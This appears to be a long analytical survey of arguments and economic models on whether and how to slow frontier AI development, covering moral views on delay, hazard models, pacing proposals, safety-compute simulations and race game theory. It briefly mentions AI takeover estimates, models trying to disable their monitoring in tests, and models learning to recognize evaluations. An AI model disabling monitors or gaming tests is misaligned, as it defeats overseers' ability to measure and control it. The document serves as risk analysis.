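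To justify delay, the chance that people would keep control for good can't be too small, because delay also loses an astronomical amount of value. Suppose a future under AI would be half as good as one under people. If preventing a takeover gives people a 1% chance of keeping control for good, removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth about 100,000 years of delay. If the chance is one in a billion, the smallest that Denkenberger mentioned, it is worth about four days. Barnett's argument therefore works only if people are almost certain to lose control anyway.

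He also objects more broadly that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over the next thirty years, and almost nobody would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion. Charlie Guthmann replied in the comments that some outcomes are easier to predict than others. In his example, someone who visited the chimpanzees of five million years ago and heard that humans were coming could have predicted very little about human history, but might have guessed that chimpanzees would lose out.

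The long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict because extinction is permanent. It is harder to predict whether a particular slowdown would make extinction less likely, but that forecast covers years or decades rather than billions of years. If a slowdown is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the astronomical effects on future people cancel out and the effects on living people decide the matter. But the effects on future people don't cancel out if there is good reason to expect even a slight reduction in the risk.

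### The harm to people alive now

Barnett thinks the harm that delay does to living people is much clearer. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die in that decade. At the present death rate the number would be 620 million, which doesn't change his conclusion. By a simple count of lives, delay breaks even if each year of it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. The break-even point is generally higher in Bostrom's timing models, because they assume a death rate about three times the actual one.

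Guthmann objected that Barnett can't call the harms of AI unpredictable and then take the benefits for granted. Guthmann estimates that drugs take at least seven years to win approval, so AGI in 2030 might have little effect on medicine until the early 2040s. Doubt about whether AI would produce cures at all reduces the expected harm of delay, but the approval time alone doesn't, since AI that arrives a year later still produces its cures a year later.

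Barnett also argues that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone could "just as easily" cure aging. Another commenter replies that curing aging is a narrow goal, while an AI could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing almost any goal on a large enough scale. An AI might be capable of both outcomes without their being equally likely.

Someone can reject the astronomical argument and still support delaying AI. Barnett himself would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He favors acceleration because he also believes that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. In his view, aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. The commenter titotal found this an odd argument for going faster, since people adapt more easily to gradual change.

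### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's 2026 paper for leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the passage that sets them aside "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for launching quickly and, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also doubts that the paper reflects what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he expects that most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and the paper doesn't discuss consent.

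Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but he thought it might be one component of a more plausible and complex view. He also thought it helps to study the components separately. He conceded that people would probably quote the paper as his critics feared. On consent, he said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from someone else's analysis of the tradeoffs.

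One critic in that discussion proposed a test case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. The critic was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, whereas under a view that counts only the welfare of living people, nothing is wrong with it. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave the future ones with large debts. That shows that governments care less about future people, but they could still care whether humanity goes extinct.

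Another commenter started from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where the risk of a fatal launch can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. The same problem arises at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the launch in the basic model comes when the risk is still 32%, which by the same reasoning is no better than killing about a third of humanity.

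Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some people care about equality of outcomes, and the second deal produces extremely unequal ones. Both replies help explain why the two deals feel different, but they rely on moral considerations that his formula leaves out.

In *Population axiology*, Greaves (2017) surveys theories of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist and finds serious objections to all of them. Several mathematical proofs show that no theory can satisfy every principle that people find compelling, so choosing a theory means giving up at least one of those principles.

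### Deciding without choosing a view

Someone who is unsure which view is right can give each a probability and choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favors whatever the total view recommends. The total view is an impersonal view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and the method comes to favor it even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

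On the person-affecting view, the ten-year delay from the start of this section causes a net loss of 540 million lives. On the impersonal view, it causes a gain of about 10<sup>28</sup> lives, assuming Bostrom's lower population figure, a billion-year future and no dangers other than AI. If a life has the same weight on both views, the average weighted by each view's probability favors delay unless the probability of the impersonal view is below about one in 20 billion billion. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which a very improbable view can decide the result because its stakes are so large.

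Moving to a theory that doesn't simply add up welfare may make little difference. One such theory is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well off people are on average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that if there are enough individuals whom our choices don't affect, many of these theories have nearly the same practical implications as additive ones.

Another option is to rescale the two views so that the gap between the best and worst choices is equally large on each. The huge numbers then no longer dominate the comparison. But in a choice between two options, this method always follows whichever view has more than half the probability, however much is at stake on the other.

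A moral parliament, which Bostrom mentioned in defending his paper, replaces averaging with negotiation. Each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. In a single majority vote on whether to slow down, a view with 51% of the seats gets everything it wants, but bargaining over several questions gives the smaller group more influence. Delegates for the impersonal view care little about a few years' difference in timing except as it affects risk, so they might support faster work on medicine in exchange for a long pause before anyone launches superintelligence. Even without a bargain, both groups would support a delay if each year of it removed well over 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk and didn't increase other dangers by as much.

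Such a bargain works only if people can speed up useful systems without speeding up dangerous ones. Guy Raveh, commenting on Barnett's post, suggested advancing biological tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents would do far more for human health than AlphaFold, and that the abilities that make them useful also make them risky. If he is right, the delegates have much less to trade, and the larger group can simply outvote the smaller one on speed.

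## Models of how much safety a slowdown buys

The case for slowing AI because of misalignment requires both that the risk is large and that extra time reduces it. Bostrom's timing models assumed that extra time helps, with safety work removing a fixed share of the risk each year. Other models first calculate how a slower pace would change the risk if researchers learned nothing, and then how much researchers would have to learn to make the delay worthwhile.

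### Danger per month and danger per advance

For misaligned AI, state hazard arises because a system in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard arises because nobody yet knows how a newly trained, stronger system will behave. The step hazard is the same however long the advance takes.

A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds state hazard (risk per month) and leaves step hazard (risk per advance) unchanged. Suppose developers make four advances with a step hazard of 0.02 each, while the systems in use carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If the advances take one year, the total hazard is 0.20. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>, which here is 18%. If they take two years, the total hazard is 0.32 and the probability is 27%. To break even, safety research on the slower schedule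 would have to cut the total hazard by 37.5%, back to 0.20.

A pause stops step hazard (the risk from each new advance) while it lasts, but people keep using existing systems. The pause therefore adds little danger if those systems are weak and a lot if they are already dangerous.

### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is the former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a race to AGI. Their simplest model covers technology as a whole and contains only state hazard. If the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A, and technology advances at speed v, the world spends a time of 1/v on each unit of progress. The total hazard is then

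∫ δ(A)/v dA,

and doubling the speed halves it.

Halting progress forever is the worst choice in this model, because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The annual hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

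Growth can also lower risk, because richer societies are more willing to give up consumption for safety. The hazard might then rise before it falls, as it has with some pollutants. In one example, the economy grows by 2% a year, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and civilization has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

The argument requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals (1 + t)<sup>k</sup> × (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>. The first factor represents dangerous technology, and accelerating it raises k. The second represents safety measures, which improve at their own rate. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If k is 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The example resembles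 the situation Amodei fears, in which AI that builds its own successors advances faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

When the danger comes from the advances themselves, the effect of speed depends on how much it raises the monthly hazard. If the monthly hazard is proportional to speed, going twice as fast doubles it but halves the months needed to make the same advances, so the total hazard stays the same. If the monthly hazard is proportional to the square of speed, going twice as fast doubles the total. A government can offset some of the added hazard by spending more on safety as progress speeds up. This spending works better when one measure covers many experiments, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, than when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

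The wealth argument also depends on governments responding well to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slowing down safer. Growth of 2% a year would also add too little wealth to make much difference during an 18-month burst of AI progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That rate can still be far below the present one, but some readers have taken the result as a general case for speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay for business executives, holds that "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure", though it also quotes a passage explaining that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.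 The results also don't support Andreessen's opposition to strict AI rules. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in the 2024 version that growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Four proposals for slowing the frontier

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, proposes four ways for the United States to slow its AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute (the computing power of their AI chips) to serve customers. The second would set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The third would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Under the fourth, independent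 assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that chance, perhaps at 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option in principle, because it slows companies only when slowing reduces risk. The group concedes that the cap allows far more risk than American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The cap also depends on the assessors' judgment, so companies could lobby the assessors, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

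Compute shares are easier to check, but auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much of the work is both. The group would therefore require companies to publish their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to make models more capable would then have to share the results with its competitors.

The group supposed that AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75%, and supposed that a good risk cap could reduce it to about 40% without letting China take the lead. The group said it was highly uncertain and gave the numbers only as an example.

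### Limiting both danger and delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan used these numbers to study whether a government could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. The limit on delay accounts for the possibility that a rival catches up. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late in the model, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

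A company in the model divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed their shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the total doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>.

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

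The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the cap. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94%. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, and at the productivity Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's numbers, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 it needs at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value (17.2 divided by 30), no plan could meet both the cap and the limit on delay.

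A productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the models. Gan found a plan that works at 0.69. In it, the company first uses all its compute for safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. It is unknown whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

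At the fitted productivity, this plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If productivity is 0.69 of the fitted value, the plan's risk rises to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the loss comes at the start, when they get no services for 30 months. The model also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during this time, and it is hard to see how a company with no paying customers could afford that. If regulators could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and then go back to serving customers with 39% of its compute. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

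These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. To get the fitted productivity, Gan assumed that a year's pause at the start would produce the fall in risk from 75% to 40%, then calculated how much researchers would have to learn during the pause. This implies that safety research with 5% of compute removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month, or 64% a year. The low final risk therefore depends on an initial guess that an extra year would help a great deal.

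The minimum productivity doesn't depend on the 75% starting risk, however. Gan got the same 0.57 and 0.69 with starting risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, as long as the cap tightened in proportion. So however dangerous people think AI is, they would still need to know how productive safety research is before they could promise a proportional reduction in risk within a year's delay.

### The same year of delay under different rules

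Gan also simulated versions of the four proposals, setting each to cause a maximum delay of 12 months. The table shows by how many percentage points each raises or lowers the 75% risk at full speed. It also includes a fifth rule, a pause during which the company moves its capability compute to safety research.

| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 |
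| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Risk cap | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| Only older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 |

The risk cap, which the AI Futures Project prefers, does poorly because the simulated company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap and then slows just enough to stay there. This keeps a dangerous model in use for many months, and if safety research is weak, those months add more danger than the research removes. Starting with a year of safety research under the same cap leaves a far lower risk, because the company does that research before its models become dangerous and diverts compute from its customers to do it.

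The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cap because the AI Futures Project expects a cap to make companies choose safer designs, pay for better monitoring and withdraw models that misbehave, and the simulated company does none of these. But the results show that a year's delay can be worth almost 60 percentage points or very little, depending on how the company uses its compute.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

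Gan's model can also test the racers' argument that slowing capabilities slows safety research too. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when more capable AI can help with the research and the danger of going too fast is greatest.

In Gan's model, the hazard that a month of pause removes is roughly

m × A − w,

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model that stays in use. At the start, with safety research at its usual 5% of compute, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so the month removes 0.117 from the total hazard. Pausing becomes less valuable over time as A shrinks and w grows. From about month 16 of the 18, it does more harm than good.

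To test whether better models would change this, Gan compared starting dates for a 12-month pause in which capability compute is moved to safety. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk by 60 points. An immediate pause is still best if productivity triples by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of what researchers learn early on also no longer applies to the final models. The best pause then starts in month 9 and cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for an immediate one.

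In these scenarios, the need for stronger models affects when to slow down much more than whether to. This would change if researchers could learn almost nothing about dangerous models from today's models, a case that a threefold improvement doesn't cover. A year's pause at the start would then be wasted. If the company then resumed its old schedule, the pause would raise the risk only from 75% to 75.7%, because early models are not very dangerous. But it would use up the whole lead over China, leaving no time for a more useful pause later.

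### Whether unused hardware causes a jump

Another objection is that chips pile up during a pause, creating a "hardware overhang" or "compute overhang" that lets developers advance much faster when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project calls the unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it most under international agreements, which could last for years or decades before collapsing. In an earlier plan, it proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's compute if such an agreement broke down.

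In Gan's model, however, this catch-up effect can make a pause safer. In one scenario, safety research achieves nothing, and a company pauses for a year at the start, then resumes with half of its much larger stock of compute. It finishes only about five months late. The wait adds 0.03 to the total hazard, but the company then passes through the more dangerous levels of capability faster, which removes 0.20. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the AI model in use during the wait is already dangerous.

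This result doesn't refute the overhang argument, because Gan assumes that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed, which makes a sudden jump no more dangerous than a gradual climb. People who worry about an overhang believe a sudden jump is more dangerous, because developers would have less time to notice and fix problems between one system and the next. If the monthly step hazard instead grew with the square of speed, a company that resumed at twice its old pace would face twice the total step hazard for the same advance.

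Limits on how fast developers may go after the pause could prevent the jump. In the plan that begins with a year of safety research, the company then returns to its original pace and uses its extra chips for safety. The overhang is therefore mainly an objection to pauses that end without such limits.

A steady slowdown avoids the jump, but it has no catch-up effect to offset the added months. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum compute shares that lengthen development from 18 to 30 months raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

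### Paying for safety without delay

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down, by taking the compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the company spreads this loss evenly, safety research can grow from 5% of compute to almost 15%.

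The company does better to spend more of its safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. This cuts the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, without delaying any new capability. Allowing the company to cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. On these assumptions, a high risk of misalignment is a good reason to do more safety research but only a weak reason to slow down, unless customers can bear a larger loss. The plans that reduce the risk to 8% or less delay every new capability by 7.5 to 12 months and use far more safety compute.

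Slowing capability research also harms customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the research is finished. Taking compute from customers does less harm if they would eventually receive more than 63.5% of the total. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. The choice also depends on how much compute the company already uses for capability research. If the share is above about 64%, taking compute from that research does less harm, even if customers could use everything it would later free. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

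### Measuring the productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and for Gan's scenario the measurement would have to be quite precise. Keeping both promises first becomes conceivable at 0.57 times the fitted productivity, where a year of safety research with 5% of compute removes about 45% of the hazard. A known plan works at 0.69 times the fitted productivity, where the same research removes about 51%.

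One approach is to count how often a model does something dangerous in realistic tests, such as trying to disable its monitoring, then spend a fixed amount of compute on making it safer and count again. Because the model is no more capable than before, any fall in the rate would come from the safety work. Repeating this with different amounts of compute would show how quickly the returns diminish. Gan assumes they diminish fast, so that moving from 5% of compute to all of it speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

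The AI Futures Project wants companies to begin with a trial in which they reserve 5% to 20% of their compute for safety research and publish the results. Such a trial could supply the data if companies also recorded how much compute each project used and outside evaluators tested the models before and after. The evaluators would count small failures rather than catastrophes, and would have to check that a lower count didn't just mean the model had learned to recognize the tests.

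Researchers would also need to apply the safety methods unchanged to the next, more capable model to see how much of the protection carries over. If only half of it lasted through the 18 months, the plan that works at 0.69 times the fitted productivity would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity, which is more than the AI Futures Project's numbers imply.

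## Models of competition between developers

A common objection to slowing down is that somebody else will build the same systems anyway. If so, delay prevents nothing, no matter how productive the extra months of safety research are. Economists and philosophers have examined this objection with models in which each company or country chooses its own speed, knowing that its rivals are doing the same. In nearly all of these models, competition makes developers go faster. Whether it also makes slowing down pointless depends mainly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

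### The first race model

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model, each developer has a capability, meaning how fast it could build transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which slows it down. The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

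Developers also have some degree of enmity, e, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, a safe victory by a rival is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can raise its safety until these are equal, at

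s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the risk to 40%. If the two developers are level, neither can maintain any safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises with more developers and when developers know more about each other's capabilities.

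In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so the payoffs favor racing. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than coming second would need a different model.

### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. This happens because a company with more rivals has more to gain from speed. A company with no rivals has nobody to overtake, while one of two equal companies can compete for the other's 50% chance of winning, and one of ten can compete for the 90% that the others hold.

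They also find a critical number of companies, above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 100 to its builder, and a catastrophe costs every company 300 and has a 40% probability whoever wins. The expected value of building AGI is then 60 minus 120, or −60. If one of two equal companies drops out, its rival builds AGI and it still expects to lose 120. If it stays in, it also has a half chance at the 60, so it expects to lose only 90. It therefore stays, although both companies would be better off if neither built AGI. Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), writing that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

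Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of companies. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work while also moving faster. In that case, limits on computing power could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

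*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time is lost to competition. Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months at full speed and a 75% risk of catastrophe, but now three companies compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a company's odds of winning it. Under a common rule, all three devote the same share of compute to capability research, chosen to maximize their combined expected profits. Safety research gets 5% of compute throughout.

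| Situation | Months of development | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who gets the prize | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 30 | 47% |

The common rule is much slower because it lowers the safety gain needed to justify a month of delay. Companies acting together accept another month if it reduces the total hazard by at least 0.0025, which is enough to make up for getting their profits later. A company racing two others accepts it only if the reduction is at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 makes up for the later profits, 0.005 is needed because the company counts only its own third of the harm, and 0.075 is needed because the delay would make its rivals more likely to win the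 prize.

Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would take 18 months, which means the model can't be used to predict how fast real companies will go. It does show how profit-seeking companies could collectively prefer to take almost six years and still finish in a year and a half. The last row matters if a foreign rival is about a year behind. In that case, a domestic rule could lower the risk from 75% to 47%. Lowering it to 6% would also require companies to move compute to safety research.

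### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used a prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing. In this game, racing is the dominant strategy, although both sides would prefer that neither raced. In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best by copying the other. The difference matters for treaties because a side in a prisoner's dilemma will break an agreement unless somebody punishes it, while a side in a trust game will keep one as long as it believes the other side is keeping it too.

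A single example can produce either game. Two equal rivals each decide whether to race or to pause for safety, and one eventually wins. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused, and a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by C. A side that races alone wins 90% of the time. These illustrative numbers give the following expected payoffs.

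| What the two sides do | Expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This side races alone | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.63 | −0.59 | −3.29 |
| This side pauses alone | 0.1 − 0.135C | −0.04 | −1.25 | −3.95 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −1.08 | −4.08 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.765 − 0.135C > 0.5, which means C is below about 1.96. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.425 − 0.15C > 0.1 − 0.135C, which means C is below about 21.7. So whatever the rival does, racing is best if C is below about 1.96 and pausing is best if C is above about 21.7. Between these values, each side does best by matching the other.

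The upper limit is so high because pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%, since the racer usually wins, and cuts the pauser's own chance of winning from 50% to 10%. The objection that somebody else will build it anyway is therefore a good reason not to pause alone over most of the range, but it is a good reason to refuse a joint pause only if C is below 1.96.

C is the difference in value between losing and catastrophe, divided by the difference between winning and losing. If extinction is 0 and victory is 100, someone who rates life under a rival's AI at 20 has a C of only 0.25, and should race even if the rival has paused. Racing remains the best reply to a pause until losing is worth about 66. People who want to race often describe losing as the end of freedom, while those who want to pause often describe it as second place in a market. The two groups could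 therefore agree on the 15% risk and on how bad extinction is, but still disagree about whether to race because they value losing differently.

The amount of trust a side needs also depends on C. If C is 3, pausing is the better bet only when the rival is at least 67% likely to pause too. If C is 10, a 14% chance is enough. A lower risk of catastrophe raises the trust needed. At 5% instead of 15%, with all else equal, the prisoner's dilemma extends up to a C of 7.9 and the trust game up to 75. Competition is therefore decisive for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely or hardly worse than defeat, and it matters much less as either belief changes.

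*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler game in which neither side ever builds superintelligence if both hold back. Building it alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below

W/(W + D),

where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, and above that the game is a trust game. The post was a reply to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". By this formula, Ash is right only for someone who thinks doom is less bad than winning is good. One reader thought some leaders might come close to that, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

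The harm from losing doesn't appear in this formula, because nobody can lose while both sides hold back. It matters in the earlier example because a pause there only postpones the contest, and half of those who pause will lose it. An agreement that both sides expect to last therefore removes the fear of losing later, which is one motive for breaking it. However, both sides give up the benefits of superintelligence for as long as the agreement lasts.

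### Four worlds for two states

The example with C is a special case of a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues built the model to test the claim that a moratorium on superintelligence can never be in a state's own interest. It has two states, which can differ in capability, and it includes the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. They find four possible situations, which they call worlds.

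In the Preemption world, the states fear each other more than they fear catastrophe, and the only stable outcome is for both to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In the Trust world, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so diplomacy can affect which one occurs. In the Subversion world, the front-runner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because that is its only chance of winning.

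Subversion arises in the example if the front-runner has a 95% chance of winning when both sides take the same precautions, and C is 3. The front-runner then prefers to pause even if the laggard races. The laggard has a 5% chance of winning if it pauses too, but a 32% chance if it races alone, so it races. The overall risk of catastrophe is about 5%, all of it from the laggard.

A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker one less willing. When the rivals are equally matched, a joint pause becomes stable once C passes 1.96. When one state has a 95% chance of winning, the other will join a pause only if its own C is above about 4.6. A state that builds a lead first to negotiate from strength will therefore find it harder to get its rival to pause, unless it offers the rival a share of the benefits.

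Pausing is easier when the loser keeps some of the value of winning, or when greater technological uncertainty makes extra speed less likely to decide the outcome. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if the rivals are equal and there is little uncertainty, a lone racer wins 82% of the time and the trust game covers values of C from 1.6 to 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the range falls to between 0.8 and 5.9. If greater uncertainty instead reduces the lone racer's chance of winning to 68%, the range falls to between 0.8 and 2.2, and above 2.2 pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

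Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, between racing and a complete pause. They expect that a middle option, continuing development but putting more into safety, would sometimes be best. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker with one value of C, although a president facing an election may care more about the next four years. They think governments' fear of losing control of AI is rising, but the model can't show whether it has risen far enough.

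### If the rival will race regardless

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: making the catastrophe worse does nothing to stop the race. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players suffer a loss D. The payoffs are

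leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D. Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy even though they expect a loss.

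For instance, suppose that AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe costs 100. Players rush once AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, AGI must be worth more than 251 for deploying to have a positive expected value, but players still rush above 1.25. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait.

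The result depends on Tan comparing only leading with following. Somebody always deploys, the danger is the same whoever it is, and the players cannot both wait for the AGI to become safer. In the example with C, this is like assuming that the rival races and that a lone racer always wins, which makes racing the best reply at any value of C. But if the rival would pause, pausing is still the best reply once C exceeds 2.3.

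Tan accepts that the starting point matters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND, found that cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan explains that they model the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way, in which each player takes the other's acceleration for granted. The two results are compatible, since a government should follow Tan's logic unless it thinks its rival might still stop.

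Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a player believes its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%, and D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 100, then leading is worth an extra 10 to that player. This bonus grows in proportion to D, so if both players think this way, the ones who worry most about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

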